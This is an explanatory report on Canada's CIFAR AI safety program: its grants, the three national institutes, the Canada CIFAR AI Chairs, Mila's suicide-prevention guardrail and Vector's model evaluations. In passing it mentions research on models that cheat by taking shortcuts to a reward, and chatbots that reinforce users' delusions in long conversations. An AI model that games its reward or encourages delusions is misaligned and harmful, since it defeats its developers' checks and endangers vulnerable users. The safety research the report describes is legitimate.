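CIFAR described the 24 projects when it awarded the grants, so most of the public information about them covers plans. Papers from the first Catalyst round should be starting to appear, since those grants were for one year from mid-2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), a paper from November, acknowledges a Catalyst grant. Runtime verification means checking whether a system follows its rules while it is running, and here the rules are in ordinary language. The subject closely resembles Sheila McIlraith's project on formal rules for AI agents, but the acknowledgement does not specify which grant it refers to.

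The researchers also thank Canada's main funding agency for science and engineering, the Communications Security Establishment (the country's electronic intelligence agency), the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program, the Province of Ontario and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors. With so many funders, it is hard to tell how much of the work would have happened without the Catalyst grant.

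## How does the program draw on the national AI institutes and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs?

The national institutes and the Chairs take part in the program by winning grants, hosting the postdoctoral researchers those grants support, and running their own safety work. At least 20 of the 24 projects that CIFAR had announced by the end of March 2026 involve someone linked to an institute, and at least 16 include a Chair. The program pays for these projects, while the Chairs' long-term funding comes from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy.

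### Who pays for what

A Chair who wins a project grant receives it on top of the Chair funding.

The program also funds postdoctoral researchers. The ten Catalyst grants of June 2025 could support up to 20 of them as CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows. Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists nine Vector researchers who joined the program, four of them postdoctoral fellows. Lefaivre Škopac names one at Amii, James Benoit. Since the grants last only a year, it helps if the host has other money to keep a fellow on afterwards.

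The money for the institutes' own safety work is harder to trace. Mila (2025) says the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", almost certainly a loose translation of CAISI's French name, funded its AI Safety Studio. In the review of the program's first year, Davidson listed the Studio and a Vector study of AI models among the projects "awarded in 2025". However, the Catalyst grants and Solution Networks account for all the money in that review, so the institutes' work must have had separate funding.

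Mila's funding most likely comes from the part of the $27 million set aside to help the institutes hire safety scientists. The same money may pay for Amii's safety team, although Amii has not said so. Vector probably paid for its study from its general budget. When it announced the study, Vector Institute (2025) did not mention CAISI and named its funders as Ontario, the federal government through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, and industry sponsors.

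### Amii's Trust and Safety team

Amii spent 2025 building a five-person Trust and Safety team, made up of its leadership, two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. The team plans to look for weaknesses in frontier models and to design and test safeguards. It will draw on Amii's strength in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards.

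The team also discussed safety with companies, including at Amii's Upper Bound conference. In January 2026, Lefaivre Škopac said research projects were under way but reported no findings from them.

Amii's two newest safety grants come from the Alignment Project. One funds Bei Jiang's work on rare failures, and the other funds Linglong Kong's study of models that learn to cheat, for example by finding a shortcut to a reward without doing the task properly. According to Brooks, Kong wants to know whether developers can reliably correct this behaviour with further training while a model is in use, or whether they need more fundamental safeguards.

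### Mila's AI Safety Studio

Mila announced its AI Safety Studio in October 2025. Its head, Simona Gandrabur, had joined Mila that summer and told BetaKit she proposed working on the harm chatbots can do to users' mental health (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*). Many people use chatbots for companionship, and some long conversations have reinforced users' delusions. Several families have sued AI companies over suicides.

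The Studio develops guardrails, which are models that check a conversation from outside the chatbot. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* describes a filter that can examine a user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and the reply before the user sees it. If it detects danger, it can block the exchange, reword it or direct the user to help. Developers already put protections inside chatbots, but these tend to weaken during long and intensive use.

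On 9 July 2026, Mila released an early version of its first guardrail, which is designed to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves. Mila partnered with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source safety tools. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the model can run cheaply on an ordinary computer processor, so even a small company could afford it.

For now the guardrail checks only the chatbot's replies, one at a time. This is a serious limitation. Gandrabur told BetaKit that trouble often follows months of conversation, and a reply that looks harmless on its own can be one of hundreds that reinforce a delusion. She said the biggest challenge was getting real data on how such conversations go wrong. Mila (2026) expects later tools to assess longer conversations and users' messages.

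The Studio planned to judge its work after a year by how much distress the filters correctly detect and how often they raise false alarms. False alarms matter because a filter that is too strict could cut off someone looking for support. Mila published neither figure when it announced the release.

### Vector's tests of AI models

In April 2025, Vector's engineers published an evaluation of 11 leading models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Five of the models were open (anyone could download them) and six were closed. The 11 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere. Some benchmarks consisted of single questions, while others required a model to act as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools such as a web browser.

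The closed models generally did better than the open ones, though DeepSeek-R1 was competitive on most benchmarks. According to Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the best agents and also refused harmful requests more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All 11 models struggled with open-ended planning and did poorly on software engineering without tools designed for it.

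Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are now mainly a record of early 2025. Victor Zhong, a Chair who developed one of the benchmarks, warned at the time that evaluations "can get outdated quickly". Vector's code may stay useful longer, since the institute published it for others to reuse.

Davidson overstated the study by describing it as a check that models are safe for high-stakes settings. Some tests covered harmful requests and hacking, but many measured knowledge, reasoning and coding. Vector also has ties to two of the developers. Cohere was a sponsor when the study came out, and the 2025–26 annual report lists Google as a sponsor. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, which outsiders can check with the published code.

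Vector has since developed HumaniBench, a test of fairness, empathy and ethical reasoning, and found biases in nearly all leading models, especially biases about age, race and language. In summer 2026 it ran a course that taught companies to evaluate their own AI agents.

### How a Chair works

Chairs are normally university professors affiliated with an institute, and CIFAR can renew their five-year terms. On its page about the Chairs, CIFAR does not explain how it nominates or selects them, but a candidate presumably needs an institute's backing.

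CIFAR had $162.2 million for Chairs and committed the last $24 million in May 2026, according to *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). The $24 million supports 42 new and renewed Chairs, an average of about $570,000 each over five years, or $114,000 a year. On average, a Chair receives slightly more per year than a team in the first Catalyst round, which was funded for one year.

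Chairs also have more freedom than holders of program grants, which pay for specific projects that CIFAR has approved. In *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025), Liam Paull, a Chair at Mila who works on robotics, described his funding as unrestricted and said it allowed "slow science". Gauthier Gidel, who holds both a Chair and a Catalyst grant, said his Chair funding had let him hire a postdoctoral researcher early in his career and pursue long-term topics.

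### Chairs among the grant holders

The table counts Chairs in CIFAR's grant announcements. The last column includes faculty affiliates, who have a looser connection to an institute than its full faculty members.

| Round | Projects | Projects with a Chair | Projects with a Chair named first | Projects linked to an institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, June 2025 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | At least 1 | 0 | 2 |
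| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Catalyst, social sciences and humanities, March 2026 | 8 | 2 | 0 | At least 4 |
| Total | 24 | At least 16 | 12 | At least 20 |

Canada CIFAR AI Chairs lead three of the four Alignment Project grants. Amii also described the fourth recipient, Yonatan Kahn, as a Chair, but CIFAR does not describe him as one, and Vector lists him as a faculty affiliate. None of the four Solution Network co-directors appears to be a Chair, but Wenhu Chen, a member of the network on Nigerian Pidgin, is one.

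The Chairs' share fell sharply in March 2026 because that round was for the social sciences and humanities, where few Chairs work. The fall shows that CIFAR can reach other researchers by changing a competition's rules, but it isn't evidence that the program is gradually spreading beyond the Chairs. CIFAR also funded more projects in that round than it had planned, which suggests that it received enough good proposals.

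Even so, the first-named researchers on those eight projects come from only four universities: three from Toronto, two each from British Columbia and Waterloo, and one from Montréal. Across all rounds, University of Toronto researchers are named first on nine of the 24 projects. No first-named researcher is at a university in Saskatchewan, Manitoba or the Atlantic provinces, although two teams include partners in Saskatchewan.

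### More Chairs, but not necessarily more safety research

Under "AI for All", the government plans to increase the number of Chairs to nearly 200. There were 143 at the start, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. The earlier figure of about 70 additional Chairs implies a starting total of about 130, which may be an older count. CIFAR named six more Chairs in November 2026, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. That would bring the total to 149 if nobody had left since May.

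The expansion came as the earlier funding ran out. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had asked for another $186 million to extend the Chairs program to 2036, and by May 2026 they had no funds for further appointments.

Some recent Chairs work on safety. In October 2025 CIFAR appointed David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at Mila, and Zhijing Jin of Vector, who simulates groups of AI agents to understand how they behave. Jin has since won an Alignment Project grant and joined one of the March 2026 projects. Krueger does not lead any of the 24 projects. AJung Moon, one of the November 2026 appointments, develops ways to evaluate the safety of robots before people use them.

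The Chairs program funds AI research of every kind. *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) describes a group whose subjects included drug discovery, self-driving cars and materials for solar cells. In May 2026 CIFAR renewed the Chairs of David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety, and Jeff Clune, who had recently co-founded a company that is trying to build self-improving AI. University Affairs does not mention any of the about 50 new Chairs being reserved for safety. The new Chairs would enlarge the CAISI program's pool of possible applicants, but how many of them study safety will depend on whom the institutes recruit.

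### The case for and against building on three centres

CIFAR planned from the start to work closely with the three institutes. This makes sense because the program can't afford to build its own laboratories, and the institutes already have engineers, students and computing power. Vector, for example, had helped the UK AI Security Institute create Inspect Evals, an open-source platform for safety tests. Mila released a tool nine months after announcing its Studio, which would have been difficult for a professor with a one-year grant and no engineering staff.

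The institutes also include researchers outside their home cities, and Amii's Chairs include professors in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Ontario. Amii has recently recruited from a wider range of disciplines too, and its new researchers include a biologist and Blair Attard-Frost, a prominent voice on AI policy. Amii paid for much of this growth through a $30 million recruitment campaign that brought 25 researchers to Alberta, with support from CIFAR under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026).

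The program risks giving money to researchers who already have it. Chairs have funded laboratories and well-known colleagues, which help them write stronger applications, and each grant strengthens their next application. Yet a Catalyst grant may make less difference to them than to other researchers. A $100,000 grant roughly doubles an average Chair's CIFAR funding for one year, but it may determine whether a researcher without such support can do the project.

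Concentration may also narrow the questions that researchers ask. The projects on Indigenous governance and on repeated political conversations with chatbots both came from the March 2026 round, and CIFAR's descriptions don't link either project to an institute. The May 2026 Chairs were also concentrated, with 24 of the 42 at the University of Alberta, according to CTV News' *Feds pledge $24M to further increase Canadian AI research*.

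Relying on the institutes is easier to justify for technical research than for work on law, politics or culture, where much of the expertise is outside them. CIFAR could hold more rounds like the one in March 2026 and drop the rule that every Solution Network must include someone from an institute. A team in Halifax or Winnipeg could still invite an institute researcher if it needed one.
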